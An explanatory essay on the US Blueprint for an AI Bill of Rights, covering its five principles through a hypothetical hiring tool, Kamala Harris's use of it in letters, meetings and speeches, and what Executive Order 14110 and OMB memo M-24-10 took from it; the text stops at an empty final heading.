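# Kamala Harris and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

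## The Blueprint and its five principles

The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* is a 73-page white paper on how companies and governments should build and use software that affects people's rights and livelihoods. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the President on science, published it on 4 October 2022, when Kamala Harris was Vice President under President Joe Biden. Five short principles take up the first few pages. Most of the rest is a technical companion, which gives the reasons for each principle, the steps OSTP expected of anyone building or running such software, and examples of laws and practices that already work that way.

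### Origin

OSTP had announced the project a year earlier, on 8 October 2021, in *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World*, a *Wired* article by OSTP's director, Eric Lander, and his deputy for science and society, Alondra Nelson. Lander and Nelson (2021) argued that Americans had adopted the first Bill of Rights to guard against the powerful government they had just created, and now needed another to guard against the powerful technologies they had created. They suggested four rights as a start. People should know when AI influences a decision about their civil rights, be free from AI that nobody has carefully audited, be free from pervasive or discriminatory surveillance, and have recourse when an algorithm harms them. All four appear in the Blueprint in some form. Lander and Nelson also suggested ways the government might enforce such rights, such as refusing to buy products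 that violated them, but the Blueprint has no enforcement mechanism.

Most of the public consultation took place in November 2021. In *Join the Effort to Create a Bill of Rights for an Automated Society* (2021), OSTP announced six panel discussions, each co-hosted by an outside organisation, and two online listening sessions on biometrics, the technology that identifies people or infers things about them from their faces, voices or movements. More than 300 people attended the listening sessions. A formal request for information on biometrics received 130 responses, including ones from the American Civil Liberties Union, the Teamsters, Google, Palantir and the facial recognition company Clearview AI.

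Nelson led the drafting and announced the result with two OSTP colleagues. In their launch post, *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022) wrote that they had heard from hundreds of people, including high school students and chief executives. Much of the work took place inside government, and Nelson said in White House remarks on launch day that more than 30 agencies, departments and components had taken part. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who was also on the team, told Hendrix (2022) in an interview, *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, that the text took so long partly because everyone in government had to be comfortable with it.

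### Which systems it covers

The Blueprint applies to automated systems that could "meaningfully impact" the public's rights, opportunities, or access to critical resources or services. OSTP defined an automated system as any system, software or process that uses computation to determine outcomes, make or aid decisions, inform policy implementation, collect data, or otherwise interact with people.

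The first part excludes only "passive computing infrastructure" such as web hosting and data storage. Both a neural network and a spreadsheet formula that ranks prospective tenants would qualify. Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that the breadth was deliberate, because what people called AI in October 2022 could change by November.

So the second part of the test almost entirely determines which systems the Blueprint covers. It concerns civil rights and liberties such as voting, speech and privacy; opportunities in education, housing, credit and work; and services such as health care, banking and government benefits. The Blueprint's appendix lists examples of both public and private systems, from credit scoring and tenant screening to licence plate readers and electrical grid controls. OSTP did not define "meaningfully", which leaves borderline cases to judgement.

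The Blueprint clearly covers hiring tools. Suppose an employer buys software that scores job applications and passes the highest-scoring ones to a recruiter, and nobody reads the rest. This hypothetical tool is ordinary enough to show what each principle would mean in practice.

### Safe and effective systems

The first principle is that a system should work and should not endanger the people it affects. OSTP expected developers to consult those people and outside experts before launch, when a bad idea is still easy to drop. They should then test the system in conditions as close as possible to real use. A system fails if it performs worse than the process or people it would replace, and a decision not to deploy has to be a possible result of the test. After launch, the organisation should keep monitoring performance, make named people responsible for fixing or withdrawing the system, and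 give independent evaluators access to it.

The Blueprint cites a commercial model that hundreds of US hospitals had adopted to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An independent study then found that the model performed worse than its designer claimed and that its false alarms were causing "alert fatigue", in which staff stop responding to warnings because they see so many.

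Before relying on the hiring tool, the employer would run it on past applications and check whether the people it scores highly turned out to be good at the job. If recruiters reading the same applications choose better, the employer should not use the tool. The employer should also be able to justify each piece of information the tool uses. OSTP ruled out relying on history alone, so an employer should not score applicants on where they studied just because most past hires came from certain universities.

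### Algorithmic discrimination protections

OSTP defined algorithmic discrimination as occurring when automated systems "contribute to unjustified different treatment or impacts" that disfavour people because of race, sex, religion, age, disability or another legally protected trait. The software need only "contribute", not be the sole cause, so a decision can still be discriminatory if a person gives final approval. The word "unjustified" means that a difference in outcomes is not automatically discrimination. The definition is also broader than the law, since OSTP wrote only that such discrimination "may" be illegal, depending on the circumstances.

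Under the Blueprint, developers should consider who could lose out while they are designing the system, and use data that represents the people it will judge. They should check for proxies, which are data that can stand in for a protected trait because they correlate with it, as a postcode can for race. They should also carry out a disparity assessment, measuring how the system treats different groups both before launch and in use. Whoever runs the system should record every disparity and the justification for continuing despite it. If several models would do the job, they should choose the one with the least adverse impact. If they cannot reduce a serious disparity enough, they should reconsider using the system at all. OSTP wanted the results published whenever possible.

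The Blueprint describes a real hiring tool that had learned the features of a company's existing employees, who were mostly men, and marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". OSTP didn't name the company, but its endnote cites a Reuters report about Amazon. Goodman (2018), in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, writes that Amazon engineers began building the tool in 2014 and that the company dropped it after the bias became clear.

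If 100 men and 100 women apply and the invented tool passes 60 of the men and 42 of the women, the selection rates are 0.60 and 0.42. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70.

The Blueprint sets no numerical threshold, so it can't settle whether 0.70 is too low. The familiar yardstick is the four-fifths rule of thumb in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under that rule, a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate generally counted as evidence of adverse impact. Four-fifths of 60 is 48, so the tool would need to select six more women to reach that level. The shortfall would be a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove that the employer had broken the law.

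The Blueprint is stricter than the four-fifths rule of thumb about smaller gaps. If the tool had passed 51 women, the ratio would be 0.85 and the employer would satisfy the rule, but OSTP would still expect a written record of the gap and a justification for it. The Blueprint is vaguer about measurement, because OSTP asked for "a broad set of measures" without ranking them. One of these is calibration, which here means that men and women with the same score turn out equally good at the job. A tool can be well calibrated and still pass far fewer women, and the Blueprint has no rule for which result should take precedence.

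The employer would then look for the cause. Perhaps the software penalises gaps in employment, which are more common among women because they more often take time out to raise children. The employer could remove that factor, run the test again and compare the ratios.

### Data privacy

Under the third principle, an organisation should collect only the data it strictly needs for a specific purpose, and delete it on a set schedule. OSTP wrote that the long terms of service people click through without reading are "not an adequate mechanism for protecting privacy". Requests for consent should be short and specific, and people should be able to refuse or withdraw consent without penalty where feasible. People should also be able to see and correct the data an organisation holds about them. OSTP called for stricter rules in sensitive domains, including health, employment, education, criminal justice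 and personal finance. Organisations should not sell sensitive data, and should use it only for functions necessary to that domain unless the person agrees to other uses. OSTP also opposed continuous surveillance in workplaces and public schools.

The Blueprint cites machines that people with sleep apnea use at night to keep their airways open, which sent usage data to patients' insurers. The insurers could then refuse to pay for a machine if the patient was not using it enough. Patients had not known that anyone but their doctor was monitoring their use.

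Employment is a sensitive domain, so the stricter rules apply to the invented tool. The employer could ask for work history and the results of a relevant skills test. It should not search applicants' social media accounts for clues to their personality, or sell their applications to a data broker. It would need applicants' permission to train the next version of the software on this year's applications.

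This principle is in tension with the one before it. An employer cannot calculate a ratio of 0.70 without knowing which applicants are women, and information about race or disability is even more sensitive. OSTP's solution let organisations collect demographic data for the disparity assessment but had them keep it separate from the data the system uses. OSTP added that a sample would be enough in some cases.

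### Notice and explanation

People should know that an automated system is in use, and how and why it contributed to a decision about them. OSTP expected organisations to publish a plain-language description of the system, say who is responsible for it, and notify people before or while it affects them. An explanation should come with the decision or soon after, and it should accurately describe how the system reached its result, because a plausible story made up afterwards doesn't help someone contest an error. For the highest-risk uses, OSTP wanted only models whose full behaviour people can explain in advance, which would exclude much of modern machine learning.

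The case of an older client with disabilities shows what happens without notice. The client lost home care funded by Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and the client's lawyer could not work out why. The lawyer learned only from a witness at a court hearing that the state had recently adopted a new algorithm to determine eligibility.

With the hiring tool, the employer would tell applicants in the job advertisement that software scores their applications and which company made the software. An applicant the tool rejected would get the actual reason, such as a low score for having less than three years' experience with a particular programming language, rather than a form letter about the high standard of applicants.

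### Human alternatives, consideration, and fallback

Under the last principle, people should be able to opt out of an automated system in favour of a human where appropriate, without delay or disadvantage. OSTP tied "appropriate" to what people can reasonably expect in the setting, which makes this the most qualified of the five principles. The right to turn to a human when the system fails or makes a mistake is less qualified. That person should be trained, including in how to resist automation bias (the tendency to defer to a computer's answer), and should have the authority to replace the system's decision. In sensitive domains, a person should consider any high-risk decision before it takes effect.

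Colorado's unemployment benefits system required applicants to verify their identity with a smartphone. It offered no readily available human alternative, and many people could not get their benefits.

At the invented company, an applicant could ask for a recruiter to read her application instead of the software, or ask for a review after a rejection. If the recruiter disagrees with the score, the applicant goes through to the interview and the employer corrects the record so that the old score does not affect the next round. The employer should also publish how many people ask for a review and how long they wait. This may be the most expensive of the five principles for a company that bought the software to avoid having staff read most applications.

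### Legal status and exemptions

OSTP wrote in the Blueprint's legal notice that the document is "non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy". It does not change the meaning of any existing law or create a right that a person could enforce in court, so the woman whom the hiring tool rejected could not sue the employer for ignoring it. She might have a claim under the civil rights laws, but she would have had that claim without the Blueprint. OSTP acknowledged that some of the protections were already law and that others would need new laws or policies.

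The notice also gives government agencies wide latitude. The principles do not stop agencies from doing anything the law already allows, and OSTP specifically named policing, intelligence and national security work. Police may need to adjust or withhold notice to protect their sources and methods. For national security and defence, OSTP pointed to separate safeguards, such as the Defense Department's ethical principles for AI, which the Blueprint can inform "where feasible". Policing is among the areas where this latitude is widest, and OSTP drew several of its own examples of harm from it. In one, an algorithm kept sending police back to neighbourhoods they already patrolled, whether or not those had the most crime, because it was learning from arrests made on earlier patrols.

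### What it leaves out

The Blueprint does not cover people losing control of advanced AI systems, or AI helping someone build a weapon or causing some other catastrophe. It also does not discuss general-purpose models, which can write, code and answer questions on almost any subject. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight weeks after the Blueprint was published. The Blueprint does mention generative AI apps that produce fake nude images of real people, but as a harm to the individuals pictured.

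Some of the wording could apply more broadly. The Blueprint covers automated systems that "may not yet exist", and under its first principle, developers should not build systems that foreseeably endanger a person or a community, and should be ready to take a system out of use. But the tests OSTP described are for a system with a known job in a known setting, like the sepsis model or the hiring tool. They do not check for dangerous abilities the developer never intended, and OSTP did not consider what to do about a system its operators cannot switch off.

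## How Harris used the Blueprint in meetings and speeches

### The 2018 letters

Harris asked federal agencies about biased software four years before OSTP published the Blueprint. In September 2018, when she was a senator for California, she and six other members of Congress sent three letters about facial recognition and related tools. They wrote to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces laws against workplace discrimination; the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices; and the FBI.

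Harris and Senators Patty Murray and Elizabeth Warren wrote to the EEOC on 17 September, according to Petersen's (2018) *Senators Express Concern Over Discriminatory Implications of Facial Recognition Tech*. The American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts reproduced the letter's main example in Privacy SOS's *Senators join activists, shareholders, and tech workers in demanding answers*. In the example, an African American woman applies to a company that uses facial analysis to compare candidates' mannerisms with those of its top managers. The software may read her expressions less accurately than a white man's. If the managers are mostly white men, it may also mark her down for not resembling them, even though the resemblance may have nothing to do with the job. And if the managers are alike because past promotions were biased, the software would repeat that bias and make it look scientific.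 According to Quartz's *Senators are asking whether artificial intelligence could violate US civil rights laws*, the senators asked the EEOC to determine whether employers using such tools might be breaking any of three laws: the Equal Pay Act of 1963, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990.

In their letter to the FTC, Harris and her colleagues gave the example of a Black woman whom facial recognition wrongly identifies as a shoplifter, according to Biometric Update's *U.S. Senator calls on regulators to consider bias in facial recognition*. Police arrest her, and the arrest later makes it harder for her to get housing, a job or credit. The senators asked whether a company breaks the law if it doesn't tell customers that its system is biased. They also asked the FBI whether it had acted on 2016 recommendations about accuracy from the Government Accountability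 Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

Harris was concerned about civil rights harms before the Blueprint was published. The hiring software in her EEOC letter, like the Amazon tool that OSTP later cited, favours people who resemble the existing staff. In her letters she also raised two remedies that OSTP later proposed, testing for bias and telling people about it. But in 2018 she had no federal standard for automated systems to cite, and could only ask whether laws from before 1991 applied to them. The Blueprint gave her a non-binding standard and a defined term. Her FTC letter had warned of "gender, racial, age, and other biases", but by October 2023 she was using the Blueprint's term, "algorithmic discrimination".

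### The meetings of May and July 2023

On 4 May 2023 Harris met the chief executives of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023), the meeting was meant to underline that companies must make sure their products are safe before releasing them. The Center for American Progress' *White House Must Take More Action To Address AI Concerns* (2023), a column from a left-leaning think tank, had predicted that much of the discussion would be about the Blueprint.

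The Blueprint probably wasn't the main focus of Harris's May 2023 meeting with AI company executives. The White House readout listed three main subjects: companies being more open about their systems, ways to check that the systems are safe and effective, and protection against attacks. The second overlaps with the Blueprint's first principle, but none of the three is mainly about discrimination or what a person can do about a bad decision. According to the readout, officials asked the companies to act consistently with the Blueprint and with the NIST framework, a voluntary guide to managing AI risk that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had published in January. The readout also listed the Blueprint among the administration's earlier actions.

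Harris did not mention the Blueprint in *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs* (Harris, 2023). She named civil rights and privacy among the things AI could threaten, but explained her interest through her career. As California's attorney general, she had worked to protect older people from online scams and women and girls from online harassment, and had set up a privacy unit. As a senator, she had helped investigate Russian interference in the 2016 election. She wrote that companies had an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" for the safety and security of their products, and that they had to obey existing laws. The Blueprint creates no legal duties, so the legal part of that responsibility could not have come from it.

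On 12 July Harris met ten leaders of consumer, labour and civil rights groups, including the heads of AARP, which represents older Americans, and the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of trade unions. This time the Blueprint was central to the official account. According to the White House readout, officials and guests agreed on the need for safeguards consistent with the administration's efforts to implement the Blueprint. Gaynor (2023), who covered the event for the rest of the press, recorded in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of July 12, 2023* that a White House official had told reporters Harris would highlight that work.

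It's less clear that Harris used the Blueprint in public. Gaynor's highlights of her eight-minute opening include racial bias, misinformation and the need to understand what AI systems learn from, but not the Blueprint, though she may have mentioned it elsewhere in the opening. Her explanation that AI is "kind of a fancy thing" and "it's two letters" spread most widely. According to The Independent's *Kamala Harris called out for awkward description of AI*, a clip of it drew more than 800,000 views and a good deal of mockery.

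The White House credited the civil society leaders with bringing "real world examples" to the meeting: older people targeted by AI scams, women denied job interviews by a biased algorithm, and warehouse workers whose automated trackers pushed them to skip breaks. The note that Gaynor received before Harris spoke contains all three in nearly the same words, so White House staff had evidently chosen them in advance, perhaps after talking to the guests. Denying the women interviews is a clear case of algorithmic discrimination, and the trackers are the kind of continuous workplace surveillance that OSTP opposed under the Blueprint's data privacy principle. The scams fit badly because OSTP wrote the Blueprint for organisations that might follow guidance, not for criminals who clone voices to steal money.

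The guests wanted more than a restatement of principles. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, asked for a policy on all federal use and funding of AI "grounded in the AI Bill of Rights". Her remarks, in the group's *CDT CEO Joins Vice President Harris Roundtable on AI* (2023), also warned that attention to generative AI and long-term risks could distract from harms already happening. In TheGrio's *VP Harris meets with leaders on AI and civil rights concerns* (2023), Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights called for "real meaningful regulation" and said it was better to prevent discrimination than to sue over it. OSTP's director, Arati Prabhakar, pointed out that many of the harms were already illegal. Guests also raised police use of AI, where the Blueprint gives agencies some of their widest latitude. Givens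 said in CyberScoop's *Civil society, labor and rights groups express concerns about AI* that the White House gave no immediate feedback on it.

The administration presented the Blueprint to the chief executives as one of two guides to good conduct, and to the rights groups as a programme it was carrying out. Tact probably explains part of the difference, since the rights groups already supported the principles. The meetings also dealt with different subjects. The four chief executives ran companies that were building general-purpose models, which the Blueprint does not discuss, while the rights groups had come to talk about hiring, benefits and surveillance, which it covers in detail. Few of the organisations that would have had to change the most to follow the Blueprint, such as hospitals, landlords and state benefits offices, were invited to either meeting.

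### The voluntary commitments

On 21 July 2023, Biden announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to voluntary commitments. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The fact sheet for Harris's later trip to London, in The American Presidency Project's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), describes all 15 companies' commitments as a result of her May meeting.

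There are eight commitments, grouped under safety, security and trust rather than under the Blueprint's principles. The fact sheet announcing them, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), mentions the Blueprint only as earlier work by the administration. The companies agreed to:

- test systems before release, partly with outside experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks and for wider effects on society
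- share information about managing risks with each other, governments and researchers
- protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, from theft
- make it easy for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities
- develop watermarks or other ways to show that content is AI-generated
- publish what their systems can and cannot do, including effects on fairness and bias
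- prioritise research on risks to society, including discrimination and loss of privacy
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The commitments overlap only a little with the Blueprint. Testing before release matches its first principle, and the reports and research deal with discrimination and privacy. In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden described this part in firmer terms, saying companies had a duty that included "rooting out bias and discrimination". But the companies did not promise to measure and fix differences in how their systems treat different groups, to explain a decision to the person it affects, or to let that person turn to a human. Many of those duties would fall on whoever uses a model to make decisions. If an employer built a hiring tool on one of these models, the commitments would not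 bind the employer.

### Who created the Blueprint

Harris introduced Biden on 30 October 2023, before he signed Executive Order 14110. The White House's *Remarks by President Biden and Vice President Harris on the Administration's Commitment* (2023) records her account of the Blueprint's origin. She said that before generative AI became famous, she and Biden had convened computer scientists, civil rights leaders, legal scholars and business leaders to deal with "predictable threats, such as algorithmic discrimination, data privacy violations, and deep fakes". She added, "We named it the 'Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.'" Two days later in London, she told the story in nearly the same words but ended with "we created the AI Bill of Rights".

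The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) described the Blueprint's origin differently. In its launch post, OSTP wrote that "we led a year-long process", where "we" meant Alondra Nelson and two OSTP colleagues. In the Blueprint's foreword, OSTP presented the five principles as its own work in support of Biden's vision and did not mention Harris.

Harris's claim is fair if "President Biden and I" means the administration, because OSTP is part of the Executive Office of the President and the people it consulted resemble the mix she described. Nothing in OSTP's account indicates that Harris herself ran the consultation or helped write the text.

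At the signing, Harris also said that she and Biden had worked with AI companies to get the industry to commit to the Blueprint's principles and to set a minimum baseline of responsible practice. This claim is harder to defend. The July commitments did set a baseline, but they cover only parts of the Blueprint and leave out the right to an explanation and the right to turn to a human. In London she dropped the claim and described the commitments as ranging from reporting vulnerabilities to keeping models secure, which is closer to their text. She called them "an initial step".

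In London, Harris also left out the word "Blueprint". Givens had shortened the title in July, and Biden did so at the signing. The shortened title sounds like a set of rights that people already hold, rather than a plan for one. Americans in the audience might have known the difference, but the guests also included many international partners. Harris did not tell them that the document was non-binding, although she did say that the companies' commitments were voluntary.

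### "Existential to whom?"

Harris gave the London speech at the US Embassy on 1 November 2023, the day before she joined the AI safety summit hosted by the British Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak. Her aides explained which view the speech was meant to challenge in a note that Bilbassy-Charters (2023) passed on to other reporters in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*. They wrote that many people in the debate thought governments and companies should have "an overriding focus" on catastrophic threats. Harris often responded by asking, "existential to whom?"

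According to the White House transcript, Harris first acknowledged that AI could enable cyberattacks larger than any before and help create biological weapons that "could endanger the lives of millions". She said people call these threats existential because they could endanger humanity's existence, and that they "demand global action". She then turned to threats that were already causing harm and that "to many people, also feel existential". She gave four examples, asking each time whether the harm was not existential for those affected: an older man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs, the family of a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition, and a democracy in which people cannot tell fact from fiction.

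Harris therefore proposed defining AI safety to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", meaning threats to humanity as a whole as well as to individuals, communities, institutions and the most vulnerable people.

Harris's argument depends on two meanings of "existential". In the debate she was joining, an existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future, but in her examples of harm to individuals, the word means that something could wreck a person's life. She first said that these harms "feel" existential, then dropped that qualification when she got to the questions. She also used the word loosely for catastrophic risks, because a weapon that killed millions of people would not endanger humanity's existence. Both of her catastrophic examples involve people misusing AI. She did not mention a system escaping human control, which is one of the main concerns of people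 worried about existential risk.

Her conclusion holds without the wordplay. Wrongful imprisonment is serious, AI can contribute to it, and governments can do something about it now. That is enough reason to include it in AI safety, whether or not it resembles extinction. But Harris didn't explain how to set priorities, saying only that "we must manage all these dangers". For example, she didn't suggest how a government with 100 safety experts should divide them between testing whether models can help with biological weapons and checking benefits software.

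### How well the examples fit the Blueprint

The example of the man who lost his health plan fits the Blueprint best. A faulty algorithm violates the first principle, and the man would need an explanation and a human who could correct the mistake, which the last two principles cover. The Blueprint describes a similar case in which a client lost Medicaid-funded home care and nobody could say why.

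The imprisoned father also fits, because he is the victim of an inaccurate and discriminatory system. The U.S. Senate's *Letter to DOJ re Facial Recognition and Title VI* (2024) supports the word "biased". It cites research that found the highest rates of false matches among West African, East African and East Asian people, and police data from New Orleans showing that nearly every use of facial recognition over about eleven months was on a Black person. The Blueprint describes what went wrong in this case, but it would have done less to prevent it because of its exemptions for police.

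The Blueprint only partly covers the deepfake photographs. OSTP discussed apps that make fake nude images as an example of an unsafe system, and the principle on safe systems gives developers a reason not to build one, but it doesn't address the abusive partner's conduct. The woman needs the threats to stop, and neither an explanation of how the software works nor a human alternative to it would stop them.

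Misinformation fits the Blueprint least well. The Blueprint's scope includes voting, free speech and "non-deceptive information about goods and services", but none of its five principles deals with whether political news is true. The closest is the principle on notice, which covers telling people about a system that affects them and would have to be stretched to include labelling a fake video. The watermarks in the July commitments are more relevant to misinformation.

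The two examples that fit well also resemble a passage in OSTP's launch post, which dedicated the Blueprint to people including older Americans who lost health benefits after an algorithm changed and fathers whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Ami Fields-Meyer, who wrote the post with two others, later advised Harris. Axios' *Harris tech advisers to watch* (2024) reports that he played a key role in her AI policy. The examples could plausibly have passed from the Blueprint to the embassy speech this way, though the resemblance does not show who wrote the speech. The two weaker examples are closer to Harris's earlier work on online harassment and Russian interference. Her 2018 letter to the FTC had also included a wrongful arrest, though of a woman in a shop, so the Blueprint's clearest contribution to the speech may have been the health plan example.

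The "full spectrum" is therefore wider than the Blueprint, which leaves out catastrophic risk and barely touches misinformation. In London, Harris announced a new US AI Safety Institute that, according to the fact sheet for her trip, would test models for dangerous capabilities and write guidance on harmful algorithmic discrimination. It was to start from the NIST framework, not the Blueprint. Harris also announced that ten foundations had committed more than $200 million to public-interest work on AI, including protecting rights and democracy and helping workers. Tech Policy Press' *Ami Fields-Meyer* credits Fields-Meyer with securing that money.

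### The "false choice"

Harris told the rights groups in July, and repeated in London, that it is a "false choice" to say the country can either protect the public or advance innovation. In London she added, "We can and we must do both." She asserted this more than she argued for it. Givens had used the same phrase in July and had given Harris an argument for it. She said that a system that discriminates or doesn't work also harms the businesses and agencies that rely on it. For example, an employer loses good applicants when its software rejects them.

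That holds for systems that do their job badly. It is weaker where a safeguard costs money and the customer gains little from it. An employer may be happy with a hiring tool that finds enough good people cheaply, even if it unfairly rejects many others. A rule requiring the employer to pay recruiters to review those rejections might well be worth having, but it would cancel some of the saving.

Harris put the point more strongly in July, when she said the country should not "dampen or in any way slow down innovation" that could make people's lives better, according to CyberScoop. Following the Blueprint would slow some products down, because OSTP wanted consultation and testing before launch. The two positions are compatible if a system has to pass those tests before anyone can say it improves people's lives, but Harris did not state that condition.

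In London, Harris said that without strong government oversight, some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers' wellbeing, the safety of communities and the stability of democracies. She called on Congress to pass AI and privacy laws quickly, and added that many existing privacy and consumer protection laws already applied to AI companies and were enforceable.

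## What federal rules took from the Blueprint

### The ACLU's request

On 3 August 2023, three weeks after Harris met the rights groups, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wrote to her about an executive order on AI that the White House was preparing. In the letter, *Centering Equity, Safety, and Non-Discrimination in an Executive Order on AI* (2023), ACLU national political director Deirdre Schifeling described the Blueprint and the NIST framework as an existing foundation and urged the White House to "make these principles binding".

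The ACLU wanted the order to apply all five principles to the private sector and across the government, including police and intelligence agencies. It thought the executive branch could do much of this with its existing powers. Agencies could enforce civil rights laws against companies whose software discriminates, and write standards for the industries they regulate. The government could also set conditions on the AI it buys and on AI used in federally funded state and local programmes.

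As the ACLU noted, Congress had already passed one relevant law, the AI in Government Act of 2020. It requires the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets binding rules for how federal agencies use AI, to issue a policy on that use that includes best practices for reducing discrimination. This requirement would outlast the executive order.

### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, and the Federal Register published it as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In its statement of policy on equity and civil rights, Biden listed the Blueprint, the NIST framework and an earlier order on racial equity as "important steps that have already been taken". He promised to build on them, but the promise did not itself require anyone to follow the Blueprint's five principles.

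Section 7, on civil rights, contains actual assignments:

- The Attorney General had to convene the heads of federal civil rights offices within 90 days, and report within a year on AI in criminal justice, from sentencing to predictive policing.
- The Department of Health and Human Services had to publish a plan for states that use automated systems to run public benefits. It was to cover telling recipients about the systems, checking for unjust denials and letting people appeal to a human reviewer.
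- The Department of Agriculture had to write similar guidance for the benefits it oversees.
- The housing department had to issue guidance on tenant screening software.
- The Department of Labor had a year to publish guidance for federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when they use AI in hiring.

The benefits plan addresses the kind of case Harris described in London two days later, when she spoke of a man who lost his health plan. But most of these assignments were to write guidance or reports. Under this part of the order, employers with federal contracts would have received only advice about their hiring software, and other employers would not have received even that. The order's definition of an agency excluded independent regulators such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, so Biden only "encouraged" them to act.

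Section 10.1 comes closest to what the ACLU had asked for. Biden told OMB to set required minimum practices for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. These were to include, "where appropriate", six practices "derived from" the Blueprint and the NIST framework. They match the Blueprint's principles as follows:

- consulting the public: safe and effective systems
- assessing the quality of data: safe and effective systems, and algorithmic discrimination protections
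- assessing and reducing disparate impacts and algorithmic discrimination: algorithmic discrimination protections
- giving notice that AI is in use: notice and explanation
- continuously monitoring and evaluating AI in use: safe and effective systems
- offering human consideration and remedies for adverse decisions: human alternatives, consideration, and fallback

None of the six is mainly about data privacy, which Biden covered elsewhere in the order, partly through research on privacy technology. The list also leaves out explaining a decision and letting people opt out of an automated system beforehand. The order does not separate what came from the Blueprint from what came from the NIST framework, so practices found in both, such as monitoring, are hard to credit to either. The notice and the human remedy probably owe more to the Blueprint, which OSTP wrote around what an affected person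 should be able to expect.

The order's best-known requirement for companies drew very little from the Blueprint. Section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to require reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could pose a serious security risk, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by evading human control through deception. Until the department set its own threshold, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model behave dangerously, but the order did not set a standard that a model had to pass.

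Biden based this duty on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents some power over industry for national defence. He had no similar law that let him impose all five principles on every landlord and employer. The order therefore required a few AI developers to address catastrophic risk and federal agencies to address civil rights, but it placed no new duties on most companies that use software to judge people. The ACLU had wanted much broader coverage of the private sector.

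### OMB's 2024 memorandum

Harris announced a draft of OMB's rules in London on 1 November 2023. The White House fact sheet described the draft as building on the Blueprint and the NIST framework. The public could comment until 5 December, according to OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). OMB's director, Shalanda Young, signed the final version, memorandum M-24-10, on 28 March 2024.

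*Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young 2024) set rules for safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI. AI counted as rights-impacting if its output was "a principal basis" for a decision or action about a specific person or organisation that had a legal or similarly significant effect on their civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical government services. OMB listed many uses that it presumed were safety-impacting or rights-impacting, including screening job applicants, identifying criminal suspects and deciding who can get benefits. Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer, who could overturn the presumption for a particular system only after a documented risk assessment.

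This is narrower than the Blueprint's "meaningfully impact" test. OMB also excluded software that only follows rules written by people, so the spreadsheet formula that ranks prospective tenants would fall under the Blueprint but not under M-24-10.

The duties were firmer than the Blueprint's, though. A federal agency using the hypothetical hiring tool would have to assess its likely effects, test it in realistic conditions and have someone who had not helped develop it review the results. The agency would also have to consult affected people, notify rejected applicants and, where practicable, offer them a human review and a way to opt out. If it could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it would have to stop using the tool for decisions, whereas OSTP had asked organisations only to reconsider using such a system.

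OMB required agencies to test for discrimination by looking for significant differences between demographic groups in a model's performance, such as its accuracy. This differs from the calculation that gave the hiring tool a ratio of 0.70. As with calibration, a tool could do well on OMB's test and still select far fewer women than men. OMB partly covered that case by also requiring agencies to reduce disparities that lead to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias.

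Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to follow the required practices or stop using the AI. OMB could grant one extension of up to a year. A chief AI officer could waive a requirement if following it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer had to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency generally had to publish a summary of the reasons.

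M-24-10 left several of the ACLU's requests unmet. The required practices did not apply to intelligence agencies or to AI in national security systems. They covered federal law enforcement, with exceptions, but not city police, so they would not have applied if a local force had jailed the young father Harris described because of a bad facial recognition match. OMB encouraged agencies to consider imposing the practices on programmes they fund, but declined to require it. The memorandum also created no rights for the public, so a rejected applicant still could not sue an agency for ignoring it.

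M-24-10 made OMB's own version of some of the Blueprint's recommendations binding, but the Blueprint itself remained optional. OMB named it among the sources of additional practices that agencies were "encouraged" to use where appropriate.

### Harris's announcement

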